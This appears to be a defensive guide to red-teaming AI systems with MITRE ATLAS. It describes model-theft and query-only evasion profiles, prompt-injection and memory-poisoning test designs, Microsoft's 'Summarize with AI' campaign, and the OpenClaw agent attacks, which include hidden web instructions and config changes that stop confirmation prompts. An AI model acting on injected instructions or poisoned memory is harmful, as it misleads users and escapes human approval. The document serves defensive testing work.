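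Step 7 offers three attacks that need only the model's answers. The boundary attack starts with an image that the model already gets wrong and gradually changes it to resemble the original, keeping only changes that leave the answer wrong. HopSkipJump develops the same idea and needs fewer queries. CopycatCNN sends the model many images and uses the answers to train a copy. MITRE groups all three as optimisers, but copying a model is a kind of theft and has a different ATLAS identifier from evading one. Reports of step 7 results should therefore record which attack ran.

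The chain supports Clancy's argument in one respect. If the company blocks access to the management interface from the rest of its network, the chain stops before it reaches the model. A test that begins with the model would miss this defence, and the company might then spend money making the classifier more robust when a firewall rule would have stopped this attacker.

The attack chain is not fully autonomous, though. The tester has to install the first agent, so it doesn't cover how an attacker would get into the network. In one practice environment that MITRE recommends, the tester must also add the last step by hand and choose which model to attack.

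### Tensormancer and the model thief

The "Tensormancer" profile demonstrates abilities that use TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. It creates a folder for stolen files and checks the machine for graphics processors. It then searches for TensorFlow checkpoints (saved states of a model) and copies any it finds into the folder. It installs Python and TensorFlow on the victim's machine, searches for images and runs an image classifier on them. Finally, it compresses the folder and sends it to the Caldera server.

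Only part of this profile attacks an AI system. Copying the checkpoints is model theft, but in the classification step the attacker runs a model on the victim's files. The profile is probably more useful for testing the defenders than for testing the model. Installing TensorFlow on a machine that has never had it is easy to notice, and a security team that misses both the installation and the bulk copying has a problem regardless of what the stolen files contain.

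A shorter profile, "ML Model Thief", looks for eight types of model file and sends any it finds to the server. The list includes PyTorch and ONNX files but not `.safetensors` or `.gguf`, two formats in which developers often distribute language models. A company that hosts its own language model could run the profile, see no theft, and wrongly conclude that its model is safe from theft. It should add the missing file types before running the profile.

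### How much of the matrix Arsenal reaches

MITRE lists ten Arsenal abilities under five tactics. Four gather information about networks, three deal with TensorFlow files or images, and the other three are the TorchServe and Counterfit steps. In the installation notes, MITRE also mentions an ability that finds graphics processors and several that install software, which makes eleven abilities without the installers. Counting one technique per ability, Arsenal covers at most ten of the 101 techniques in the July 2026 release, because two of the abilities look for the same TensorFlow checkpoints.

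Stockpile fills some of the gaps by supplying steps that ATLAS shares with ATT&CK, such as sending stolen files out, but it doesn't make up for the lack of attacks on language models. All of Arsenal's published abilities concern conventional models, the files that contain them or the machines around them. None sends a prompt to a chatbot, plants a document in an index or tricks an AI agent into using a tool, yet nearly two-thirds of the ATLAS matrix applies to generative or agentic systems. Arsenal has no abilities for the eleven techniques in the insurer's priority table.

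Microsoft and MITRE planned in 2023 to keep adding techniques and profiles. The recorded changes to the code stop soon afterwards:

| Software | Last recorded code change | Supported systems | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenal | 7 August 2023 | Ubuntu 18.04 or 20.04; Python 3.7 or later | Optional Caldera plugin |
| Counterfit | 4 October 2023 | Ubuntu 18.04 or later, directly or inside Windows; Python 3.8 or later | Version 1.1.0; open to new code at the last check |
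| Caldera | 2026 | Linux or macOS; Python 3.10 or later | In the Apache Incubator |

The first two dates come from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. It collected its data on Arsenal in November 2024 and on Counterfit in March 2025, so both projects may have changed since. When Ecosyste.ms last checked, Counterfit had 24 open issues and Microsoft had not archived it. Counterfit's text attacks have years in their names, and the latest is 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

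Older attack code still works against older types of model. For example, Counterfit's attacks on tabular data may be as relevant to a bank with a conventional fraud classifier as they were in 2023. Installation could be harder, because Microsoft's instructions for Counterfit use Python 3.8, the version that comes with Ubuntu 20.04, and the current Caldera needs a newer one. Arsenal gives Counterfit its own Python environment, which should help, but a team should test the combination on a spare machine before promising a client any results.

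Caldera entered the Apache Software Foundation's incubator in December 2025. The reports in the foundation's *Caldera* (2026) describe a slow start. In April 2026 one of the project's mentors complained that the Caldera team refused to use the foundation's mailing lists, and suggested it might be time to consider retiring the project. By June the code had moved to Apache, and the team had accepted five contributions since the previous report. A later report to the Apache Software Foundation (2026) still recorded no release under Apache.

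Caldera does not come with either of the ATLAS plugins, Arsenal and Almanac. The main version at the Apache Software Foundation has folders for sixteen other plugins. A copy of Caldera's introduction that Ecosyste.ms collected in April 2025 lists Arsenal among the plugins that are ready to use but not maintained by the Caldera team. A tester who finds a fault in Arsenal may therefore have to fix it without that team's help.

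### The Center's playbooks for chatbots

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has started to work on the gap for language models. The prompt-injection scenarios that Cunningham and Dotter described in May 2026 use Ansible, which runs a written list of tasks, called a playbook, on chosen machines. Ansible suits this work because one playbook can set up the same chatbot with different models. A company could then run a scenario against its present model and a proposed replacement before deciding whether to switch.

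Cunningham and Dotter also mentioned guidance and best practices for emulating attacks on AI systems. They intended to release the first code on ATLAS's GitHub account and to continue the work, including the planned Caldera plugins, in the next phase of the Center's Secure AI project.

There was no sign of a public release by early December 2026. CTID had published five newer blog posts by then, mostly about detection coverage and ways to describe attacks, and none announced playbooks or plugins for AI emulation. MITRE could have released the code without a blog post, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the code is unreleased. MITRE has released another project from the May announcement, an agent on GitHub that answers questions about ATLAS.

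For now, a team that wants to run prompt injection from Caldera should expect to write its own abilities. A command that sends a message to a chatbot is easy to write, but getting a meaningful result takes more work.

### What emulation needs for language models

Caldera works best with commands that behave predictably. An ability that can copy a file from a machine today can normally do so again tomorrow if nobody has changed the machine, but language models are less consistent.

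#### Repeated trials

Tests of a language model need several attempts, but a Caldera agent normally runs each ability only once in an operation. Whoever writes an ability can mark it as repeatable. The default planner would then repeat it forever, so Caldera disables that planner for profiles that contain repeatable abilities and recommends the batch planner instead. Repeatable abilities are useful for emulating an attacker who keeps scanning for new machines, but awkward when a tester wants an exact number of attempts, such as twenty.

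Putting the repetition inside the ability is simpler. The command can send the message twenty times and return the number of successes, which a parser saves as a fact. The team should choose the number of attempts before the run, based on how rare a failure it needs to detect. If testers stop at the first success, or carry on until they get one, the success rates before and after an update will not be comparable.

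Automation makes it more important to vary the wording of test messages. Developers who see the same message fail their build every week may block that message without fixing the weakness. The team can keep some messages fixed for comparison and write new ones for each round.

#### A rule for success

Caldera's agents return an exit code after each command, and zero usually means the command ran without an error. In the insurer's test of AML.T0086, an agent could return zero because the malicious email was sent, even if the assistant refused to act on it.

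Caldera can also define success for a whole operation. According to Caldera's *Objectives*, an adversary profile can have goals, which are facts that the operation should obtain. For AML.T0086, the goal could be the marker phrase from another claimant's file, found in the tester's outside mailbox. Searching the assistant's replies for the phrase would be less reliable, because a refusal might quote it. Caldera ends an operation once it has met all its goals, so if each attempt is a separate step, a goal of one success can end the operation before all the attempts have run.

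Other outcomes have no convenient marker. In the test of AML.T0067.000, someone has to decide whether the reply presents the invented payment limit as part of the policy or only repeats the email's claim. A second language model can judge hundreds of replies with little human effort, but it will make mistakes. People should check a sample of its verdicts, including replies it marked as safe, because a wrong "safe" verdict hides a successful attack.

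Some attempts will fail for reasons unrelated to the assistant's defences. If the mail server is down, no file reaches the attacker, and a script that doesn't check for this would record twenty successful defences. The script should send a harmless message first and discard the run if it gets no reply.

#### A reset between trials

Caldera's cleanup commands can delete a file that an ability created or restore a setting it changed. They run when the operation is over, so they can't keep one attempt from affecting the next. They also don't clear the assistant's memory unless somebody writes a command to do so.

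Suppose the team tests AML.T0080.000 by telling the assistant twenty times that a garage has changed its bank account. The assistant saves the false note on the first attempt and ignores the message on the other nineteen. Because the note stays in memory, the assistant gives the wrong account number in all twenty later claims. The team reports a success rate of 100 per cent when the true figure may be closer to 5 per cent. The reported rate can also be too low if the assistant notes after the first attempt that this garage sends suspicious messages.

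The team can avoid both errors by saving a clean copy of the memory and the document index, and restoring it before each attempt. Each attempt should also use a new conversation and a new invented claimant. Within an attempt, the memory must stay unchanged because the test depends on the false note remaining there until the later claim. The script therefore needs the start and end of each attempt, which a list of separate abilities doesn't include.

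The team should record the versions of the model, instructions and tools with the results, and the clean copy it restored. If a defence gets worse after an update, the team can put the old components back one at a time to find the cause. Restoring an old version of a rented model may be impossible, because the supplier can change the model without changing its name. The insurer should therefore run the tests on a regular schedule too, even when its own developers have changed nothing.

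## Labelling threat reports and red-team findings with ATLAS identifiers

Suppose the insurer's team finds that the claims assistant keeps in its memory a false statement about a garage's bank account that it received by email. One tester calls this memory poisoning, another calls it persistent prompt injection, and the company that built the assistant files it under data quality. If another of that company's customers later has the same problem, a search of the old reports may miss the first case.

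People who value ATLAS mainly as a common language see a benefit in labelling reports even if it doesn't improve testing. A shared identifier lets teams search for earlier cases, count how often an attack is reported, and look up the mitigations MITRE has linked to it. The benefit grows as more organisations use the identifiers, because each labelled report adds to what everyone else can search.

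Mindgard (2025) is promoting its own automated red-teaming product when it argues that teams assess similar threats in different ways, so customers can't compare results or track fixes. It has mapped its attack library to ATLAS to make the reports uniform. A shared identifier solves only part of that problem, because two suppliers can both report success with AML.T0051 even if one sent a single crude message and the other worked on the system for a week.

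The argument also assumes that people fill in the labels. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public sources that such work could draw on. One is the AI Incident Database, which held 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026. Contributors can classify each incident by type of harm, cause or the attacker's intent, but these fields are optional, and most reports give only basic details such as the title, date and organisations involved. Counts of the classified reports would therefore mostly reflect which contributors chose to fill in the fields.

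### From evidence to label

A label is easier to check if the team starts with the evidence and chooses the identifier last. For the bank account finding, the evidence is the tester's email, copies of the assistant's memory from before and after the email arrived, and the assistant's reply in a later claim. The tester then describes in a sentence what the assistant did, without ATLAS terms. A reader who disagrees with the identifier can choose another without repeating the test.

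Next the tester looks for a technique whose description fits, since names alone can be misleading. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines AML.T0080 as manipulating the context that an AI agent's language model uses. The Memory variant (AML.T0080.000) covers what the agent stores, and the Thread variant covers earlier messages in the same conversation. The tester opened the later claim in a new conversation, so Memory fits. If the team couldn't tell where the false number came from, it should use the parent technique, AML.T0080.

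Each step of an attack needs its own label, with the tactic that matches the attacker's goal at that step. The team also has to record which ATLAS release it used, because MITRE changes the entries.

A team can be certain that a behaviour happened and still doubt that the identifier fits it, so confidence in each is a separate judgement. The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, which classifies the technical causes of AI failures, offers a partial precedent. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, people who apply it can add a confidence level and quote the text that supports their choice.

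ATT&CK identifiers belong on the steps that would look the same in an attack on a system without AI. Here, the login to the garage's mailbox gets T1078, and the label should include a note that the team only assumed this step.

Here are two labels for the same finding:

| Field | Poor label | Good label |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "See test log" | The email of 3 November; the memory entry that appeared after it; the reply of 10 November |
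| Behaviour | The assistant was tricked | The assistant saved a new bank account from an email and gave it out in another claim a week later, in 6 of 20 attempts |
| Technique | AML.T0051 | AML.T0080.000, AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory |
| Tactic | Blank | Persistence |
| ATLAS release | Blank | 2026.07 |
| Confidence | "High" | Behaviour: high. Identifier: medium |
| ATT&CK | Blank | T1078 for access to the garage's mailbox; assumed, not tested |

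The poor label has some basis, since the false statement did reach the model through an email. But it covers only how the text arrived and leaves out the memory that makes the attack dangerous a week later. The good label gives only medium confidence in the identifier because MITRE's definition mentions prompting a model to add instructions or preferences to its memory, whereas this email stated a false fact. Another analyst might reasonably choose differently.

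### Microsoft's report on "Summarize with AI" buttons

Microsoft (2026) used both catalogues in a threat report on companies that plant advertising in the memory of AI assistants. These companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different such prompts from 31 companies, all real businesses rather than hackers or scammers.

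Microsoft labels three steps and explains how each one appeared in the campaign:

| Step | Tactic | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| The user clicks the button or a shared link | Execution | T1204.001, User Execution: Malicious Link (ATT&CK) |
| The pre-filled prompt gives the assistant instructions | Execution | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection |
| The prompt asks the assistant to remember the company in later conversations | Persistence | AML.T0080.000, AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory |

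These labels are useful because they identify three places where a defender can intervene. For the first two, Microsoft supplies queries that search for links to AI assistants containing words such as "remember" or "trusted". Using AML.T0051 without a sub-technique is also defensible, because the prompt enters through the user's own input box, as in direct injection, but somebody else wrote it, as in indirect injection.

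However, the table doesn't state which ATLAS release it uses or separate attempts from successes. Microsoft shows the attack working with an invented website, but it found only links in the email traffic. It says the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Some of the 50 prompts may never have changed anyone's memory settings, but a count of AML.T0080.000 across threat reports would include the campaign as if they had.

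Elsewhere in the report, Microsoft writes "AML.T0080: Memory Poisoning", which combines the parent's identifier with an informal name for the sub-technique. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* repeated this version and attributed it to ATLAS. An analyst who searches for exactly AML.T0080.000 will find Microsoft's table but miss the news article. Searching for the parent and all its variants together is safer.

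A correctly labelled report can also contain wrong numbers. The OECD runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents and hazards. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) wrongly puts the number of companies at more than 50, apparently by mistaking the number of prompts for the number of companies.

### The OpenClaw investigation

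MITRE (2026) had published a more ambitious piece of labelling, the *OpenClaw Investigation*, the day before Microsoft's report. OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is an open-source assistant that people run on their own devices and talk to through chat applications. It can carry out tasks across a user's files and accounts without waiting for approval, and users can extend it with "skills", packages that other people share. MITRE investigated four incidents from a period of ten days:

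| Date in 2026 | What happened | Result | Case study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet, read credentials from a configuration file and gave the agent orders by chat | Full control inside the container, the closed-off environment where the agent ran | AML.CS0048 |
| 26 January | Researchers shared a skill with a malicious prompt hidden inside it on ClawdHub, a public registry | The skill could run any code on the user's system | AML.CS0049 |
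| 1 February | A researcher built a web link that reached the agent's local gateway and changed its settings | One click gave control of the whole computer | AML.CS0050 |
| 3 February | Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page that the agent read | The agent ran a script and went on taking orders from a remote server | AML.CS0051 |

All four seem to be the work of researchers rather than criminals. MITRE describes the poisoned skill as a proof of concept and the one-click attack as an exercise. PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, a third-party copy of AML.CS0051, also classes the HiddenLayer attack as an exercise, and PromptRiskDB classes the exposed control interfaces the same way. The poisoned skill had more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but the researchers had exploited weaknesses in the registry's API to make it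 look trustworthy.

MITRE turned each account into a case study by dividing it into steps and labelling the steps with techniques. For example, reading the credentials in the first incident fits Credentials from AI Agent Configuration, giving orders by chat fits direct prompt injection, and the agent's use of its skills fits AI Agent Tool Invocation. The finished records are much more detailed than the summaries. AML.CS0048 has ten steps, and AML.CS0051 has eighteen, with seventeen different techniques.

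#### The attack graph

MITRE then drew the four attacks as paths in one graph to see which techniques they had in common. The most common were direct and indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation, and changes to the agent's configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes the recurring techniques as chokepoints that attackers rely on.

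Common labels made it possible to overlay four accounts by different researchers in a few days. But four demonstrations against one product are weak evidence of which techniques are most likely, and a common technique isn't necessarily a chokepoint. MITRE's summary of the one-click attack doesn't mention prompt injection, so a perfect defence against prompt injection might not stop that attack. MITRE also uses maturity as a proxy for likelihood, which the maturity scale doesn't measure.

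#### New techniques and missing mitigations

MITRE says the investigation produced seven new techniques. It calls them unique to OpenClaw but also reports that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere, so it probably means that the seven were new to ATLAS. The investigation's table has fourteen entries, including older ones such as LLM Prompt Injection, from 2023. The table gives names but no identifiers or creation dates, so the surest way to find the new techniques is to compare the ATLAS data files from before and after the investigation.

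| Tactic | Techniques | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application; Drive-by Compromise; AI Supply Chain Compromise (AI Software and Model) | Guardrails, tighter permissions, limits on tool use after the agent reads untrusted data, control of access to models |
| Execution | LLM Prompt Injection | Guardrails, limits on tool use |
| Execution | User Execution: Malicious Link | Under investigation |
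| Persistence | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Memory hardening, logging, separation of the agent's components, guardrails, tighter permissions |
| Privilege Escalation | Escape to Host | Under investigation |
| Defense Evasion | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Under investigation |
| Credential Access | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting; Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Tighter permissions |
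| Collection | Data from AI Services | Human approval |
| Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool | Human approval, guardrails, limits on tool use |
| Impact | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Human approval, guardrails, tighter permissions, limits on tool use |

The three techniques without mitigations make up most of the one-click attack. The user opens a malicious link, the attacker changes the agent's configuration so that it stops asking for confirmation, and commands then run outside the container. Anyone who labelled this attack correctly in February 2026 and looked up its techniques would have found almost no countermeasures. CVE-2026-25253, an identifier from the public list of software flaws, was more useful because its entry shows which versions of OpenClaw are affected.

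Labelling the insurer's bank account finding AML.T0051 leads to guardrails and limits on tool use, neither of which would necessarily stop the assistant from saving a false account number. AML.T0080 is the better label because it leads to memory hardening, which addresses the problem directly.

### How identifiers travel between tools

In a STIX file, every ATLAS technique is an `attack-pattern` object and every mitigation is a `course-of-action`. As dogesec shows, a `mitigates` relationship connects the two. A platform that receives a report labelled with AML.T0080 can follow these relationships and show the analyst the mitigations for that technique.

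Two threat-intelligence platforms already import the ATLAS catalogue. Filigran offers a connector that brings techniques, case studies and mitigations into OpenCTI. ThreatQuotient's *MITRE ATLAS CDF User Guide* (2025) describes two feeds for the company's own platform, one for techniques and mitigations and another for case studies. A typical run of the case study feed produced only eight reports, fewer than the 13 case studies ATLAS had at its launch in 2021. An analyst who used the platform to count techniques across case studies would miss a large part of the catalogue.

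The guide includes the data for AML.CS0010, an exercise in which Microsoft's red team disrupted one of the company's own cloud services. The attack combined ordinary steps, such as finding a valid account and stealing data, with inputs designed to mislead a model. Three features of the record could mislead an analyst:

- The exercise is stored as an `incident`, and a separate field marks it as a research finding. If a dashboard shows only the first field, the exercise will look like a real attack.
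- The report has a confidence of 75 out of 100 and the techniques have a confidence of 0. The zeros are probably a default value, since MITRE has no reason to doubt its own techniques. Neither number records how well a technique fits what happened.
- The report refers to its techniques in a plain list, with nothing to show which step came first. Teams that need the sequence can use Attack Flow, a format from CTID that connects the steps of an incident.

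Errors can also enter when one tool converts another's data. MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat intelligence, has its own version of the ATLAS list. In the November 2024 copy of MISP's *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern*, the sub-techniques for acquiring domains (AML.T0008.002) and physical countermeasures (AML.T0008.003) link to a parent whose internal code isn't the one for Acquire Infrastructure (AML.T0008). They also appear under Discovery, although Acquire Infrastructure is under Resource Development. An analyst who used these links to collect every form of Acquire Infrastructure would miss both. MISP has since updated the list, so the error may be gone.

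The ATLAS identifiers were correct even in that faulty copy, and they are the safest way to match records from different tools. Internal STIX codes are less dependable. For example, the Reconnaissance tactic (AML.TA0002) has one STIX code in ThreatQuotient's sample, created in June 2024, and another in the October 2024 release that dogesec examined, so software that matched records by STIX code would treat it as two tactics.

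Even an ATLAS identifier that matches a finding exactly may not lead to a defence. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive methods, connects attacks and defences through the "artifacts" that both affect, such as files or accounts. D3FEND's entry *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* includes the definition of AML.T0110 but no artifacts yet.

### When MITRE renames or adds techniques

Renaming is the easiest change to handle. MITRE has replaced "ML" with "AI" throughout ATLAS. For instance, AML.T0040 changed from ML Model Inference API Access to AI Model Inference API Access, and a MISP update shows the new name with the old identifier. Reports that give the identifier remain searchable, but those that give only a name can become ambiguous within months. The OpenClaw investigation lists "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application" without an identifier, so we can only presume that it is the technique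 the July 2026 release calls Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093).

An ATLAS identifier can keep the same number while its meaning changes, so readers need the release number to know which meaning applies. AML.T0053 is now AI Agent Tool Invocation, but in the October 2024 release it was LLM Plugin Compromise. An analyst who used it in 2024 probably meant that an attacker had compromised a plugin. In 2026, the same label may mean only that an attacker made an agent use a tool, and the tool may have worked as its developers intended.

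Adding techniques to ATLAS distorts counts over time. AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) was among 14 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE added in 2025 with the security company Zenity. Before then, analysts had to label attacks on an assistant's memory more broadly, for example as prompt injection. A chart of AML.T0080 by year would therefore show a rise from zero in 2025 even if attackers' behaviour had not changed. If old reports include a plain description of the behaviour, an analyst can relabel them under the new catalogue before comparing years.

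Labels should cite the version of the ATLAS data, because the ATLAS website has its own version number and the two are easy to confuse. In September 2025, for example, MITRE published version 5.0.0 of the data together with version 4.6.0 of the website.

Reports that use both catalogues need to state the version of each. In its April 2026 release of ATT&CK, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic in two, but the July 2026 release of ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic. In a table like Microsoft's, "Defense Evasion" could therefore be correct in an ATLAS row and out of date in the ATT&CK row below it. ATT&CK changed again in October 2026, with version 20. CTID's ATT&CK Sync tool helps organisations bring such changes into their own systems. MITRE keeps a copy of it with the ATLAS software, perhaps for the same purpose.

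### OWASP, NIST and what a crosswalk loses

Many people who write about attacks on AI don't use ATLAS. The security company Trellix mapped attacks on the AI agent OpenClaw to ATT&CK. ATT&CK suits one attack in Trellix's report, in which criminals trick users into pasting a command that installs password-stealing malware. It is less obviously suited to another, in which emails and documents carry hidden instructions for the agent. Anthropic also used ATT&CK in a report to classify the activity of accounts it had banned. A search for ATLAS identifiers would find neither report.

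Developers often prefer the lists from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. OWASP has one list of ten risks for applications built on language models and another for AI agents, with entries coded ASI01 to ASI10. A short list of risks is easier to build into a development process than the whole ATLAS matrix, and it focuses on what the developer has to fix. Companies can use both, as Mindgard does when it tests for risks on OWASP's language-model list and reports the attacks by ATLAS technique.

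A crosswalk is a table that translates one vocabulary into another. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw attacks* provides one for MITRE's case studies, and it shows how much detail disappears:

| Case study | Steps | Techniques | OWASP codes |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| AML.CS0048, exposed control interfaces | 10 | 10 | ASI03, ASI05 |
| AML.CS0051, control through a web page | 18 | 17 | ASI01 |

ASI01 stands for hijacking an agent's goals, which is a fair summary of how the HiddenLayer attack begins. It leaves out the script, the instructions that persist in later prompts and the remote server. A developer might not need those details to start on a repair, but an emulation team couldn't rebuild the attack from ASI01 alone, and a security analyst wouldn't know to look for traffic to the remote server. The translation also can't be reversed, because many different attacks would receive the same code.

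Information about the evidence can disappear in the same process. Adversa AI attributes the discovery of the exposed control interfaces to MITRE's research, while MITRE credits a security researcher. Adversa AI also cites the 4,000 downloads of the poisoned skill as a sign that such attacks are already under way, although the skill was a proof of concept. Readers can check the originals because Adversa AI includes the case study identifiers, which is a good reason to keep the ATLAS identifier next to any translation.

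Translating the ATLAS label for the bank account finding into the NIST taxonomy requires going back to the evidence. The NIST categories partly depend on what the attacker knew and could do, which the label doesn't record. The translator has to work out that the attacker needed a garage's mailbox but no knowledge of the model. A NIST category wouldn't show that the attack passed through an email and then the assistant's memory, because it isn't meant to record a sequence of steps. Hamin and four co-authors published the current NIST draft on 9 November 2026, and NIST is accepting comments until 18 December, so the categories may still change.

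The insurer could give each finding its ATLAS label first, then add an OWASP code for its developers, or a NIST category if a regulator asks for one. Whoever adds these should work from the description of the behaviour and the evidence, because translating from the ATLAS label alone would carry over any mistake in it.

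## The case for planning from the system instead of the matrix

In the bank account finding, the tester chose an ATLAS identifier only after writing down what the assistant did. People who plan from the system would use ATLAS only at that stage, if at all. They think a red team should work out what the system does, whom it could harm and how its parts affect each other before choosing attacks.

Microsoft's AI red team takes this view. In January 2025 it published its lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products.

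### How Microsoft's red team describes an attack

The team describes an attack with five components. The last column applies them to the insurer:

| Component | Meaning | Bank account finding |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or complete application under test | The claims assistant, with its inbox, index and memory |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A fraudster who controls a garage's mailbox |
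| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages and methods of the attack | Persistence; AML.T0080.000; an email announcing a new bank account |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The assistant saves account numbers without checking them |
| Impact | The resulting harm | Payment for a repair goes to the fraudster |

The team maps tactics and techniques to ATT&CK and ATLAS whenever it can. An identifier therefore fills part of one component, and the report can still include a finding that matches no technique.

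The actor doesn't have to be an attacker, because the team also imitates ordinary users. If an employee of the garage mistyped the new account number, the assistant would still save it and the money would go to the wrong account.

The team recommends starting with impact, although it comes last in the description. Planners should decide which harms matter, then work backwards to how someone could cause them. The same language model might help a novelist plot a book and a hospital summarize patients' records. An invented detail is harmless in the novel but could lead to the wrong treatment in the hospital. ATLAS's platform field would not show this difference, since both systems are generative AI.

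The team also observes that real attackers usually choose the simplest method that works, so testers should try plain prompts and weaknesses elsewhere in the system before computing elaborate inputs. It distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking because a fixed set of known harms will miss those that a new capability or use creates. A plan drawn only from a published list of attacks has a similar weakness.

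In one of the team's case studies, the testers played an average user of an image generator, not an attacker. They asked for scenes without specifying anyone's gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss. They classed the weakness as model bias and the impact as images that could reinforce gender stereotypes. An ATLAS identifier can record how the testers reached the model, but the request itself isn't an attack. The testers found the problem by thinking about what people use image generators for.

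### The argument and its support

The case for starting with the system has five premises:

1. The harm a weakness can do depends on what the system is for and who relies on it.
2. Many failures come from the connections between components, or between the system and people, rather than from a flaw in one component.
3. Some harm comes from ordinary use, without an attacker.
4. A general catalogue of attacks doesn't contain these facts about a particular system.
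5. No team can test everything, and what it examines first largely determines what it tests.

The conclusion is that planning should begin with the system's uses, possible harms and connections, and that mapping to ATLAS can wait.

Microsoft's lessons mainly support the premise about use and the premise about harm without an attacker. Shostack + Friends' *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, from a threat modelling blog, also supports the premise about use. It distinguishes companies that train a language model, run somebody else's, or call one over the internet, and then turns to what they use it for. For example, a company that calls a supplier's model has to worry about what each request discloses, while one that trains its own has to worry about the training data.

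#### Testing the model and missing the system

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) defend the premise about connections most fully in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They argue that red teaming began as a way for organisations to challenge their own assumptions, and that in AI it has shrunk to a search for flaws in finished models. They would keep tests of the model, which they call micro-level red teaming, and add macro-level red teaming of the whole system, with each level informing the other. For example, if testers find that the insurer's model treats any text it is given as true, the team should re-examine every place where outsiders can add text.

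Macro-level work covers seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the insurer's red team might ask whether an AI needs to read the claims inbox at all. During maintenance, it might check whether anyone would notice if the assistant's answers slowly got worse. At retirement, it would ask what happens to the notes about claimants in the assistant's memory and backups. Managers, lawyers and claims specialists could answer some of these questions better than a security tester.

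Majumdar and colleagues base their argument on history and earlier research, not their own measurements. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) provides some figures, drawn from a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about ordinary cyber red teams. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning a system or analysing its vulnerabilities. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. Published research may exaggerate this difference, since a new attack on a model is easier to publish than a routine test of a company's software.

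These figures support the complaint that testing is too narrow, but they don't show that ATLAS makes it so. A team that attacks only the model ignores much of the matrix, including most of Reconnaissance and Lateral Movement. Majumdar and colleagues say teams could use frameworks such as ATT&CK to structure and automate a large proportion of today's AI testing, but they object to treating that testing as the whole of red teaming.

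Sinha and colleagues agree that teams must test systems rather than models, but they would plan from profiles of likely attackers, including the techniques those attackers use. A team can therefore accept the premise about connections and still use a catalogue of techniques early in its planning.

#### Harm without an attacker

ATLAS catalogues adversary behaviour, so it isn't meant to cover accidents. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends including them in threat models. It describes users who overestimate an AI system, use its answers in situations its developers never intended, or accept wrong answers because mistakes are hard to spot.

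Human approval may be a weaker defence than it appears on the planner's diagram. The insurer relies on claims handlers to approve payments, but a handler who has seen several hundred correct summaries from the assistant may stop opening the documents behind them. If the assistant then confuses two claimants with the same surname, the handler may approve the wrong payment.

Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find problems like this. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as a payment to the wrong person, and the system states that could lead to them. The analyst then models who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, the analyst asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, too long or too short. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen.

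Asking these questions about payment approval would reveal several dangers. An urgent claim might never reach the handler because the assistant filed it as a duplicate. The handler might approve a payment before a corrected estimate arrives, or approve a payment to a false account.

According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), an advantage of STPA is that it doesn't presuppose how a failure will happen. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that an AI can work exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a loss. For example, the assistant may correctly repeat the account number in its memory, and the handler may correctly check the amount, but the money can still go to the wrong place if nobody is responsible for checking the account. A search for a broken component or an attacker would miss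 this.

#### Reanalysing the product for every attack

Because a general catalogue lacks facts about a particular system, somebody has to supply those facts each time they consider a technique. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel (2025), calls this top-down analysis and uses ATLAS as an example. The analyst takes one attack, goes through its steps and looks for a weakness in the product that would allow each one, then examines the product again for the next attack. The paper argues that this can't keep up as the number of attacks grows and AI systems become more complex.

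The red team would start with the assets, meaning the parts of the AI system that an attacker would want to steal or influence. It would examine the product once and record what each weakness would let someone do to each asset. It could then compare any attack's requirements with that record.

For example, anyone who emails a claim to the insurer can add a document to its index, but cannot directly read or change the documents already there. RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) needs only the ability to add a document, so it is feasible. Rewriting the genuine policy documents would require another weakness. If MITRE publishes a new technique, the planner can check what access it requires without studying the whole assistant again.

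However, the record has to stay accurate. If developers give the assistant a tool for editing the index, every conclusion that depends on the old permissions needs another check. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say that defenders will benefit most from combining the two approaches, and they suggest adding information about assets to ATLAS. Their paper makes a good case for analysing the system first and then going through the matrix.

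### The reply from ATLAS users

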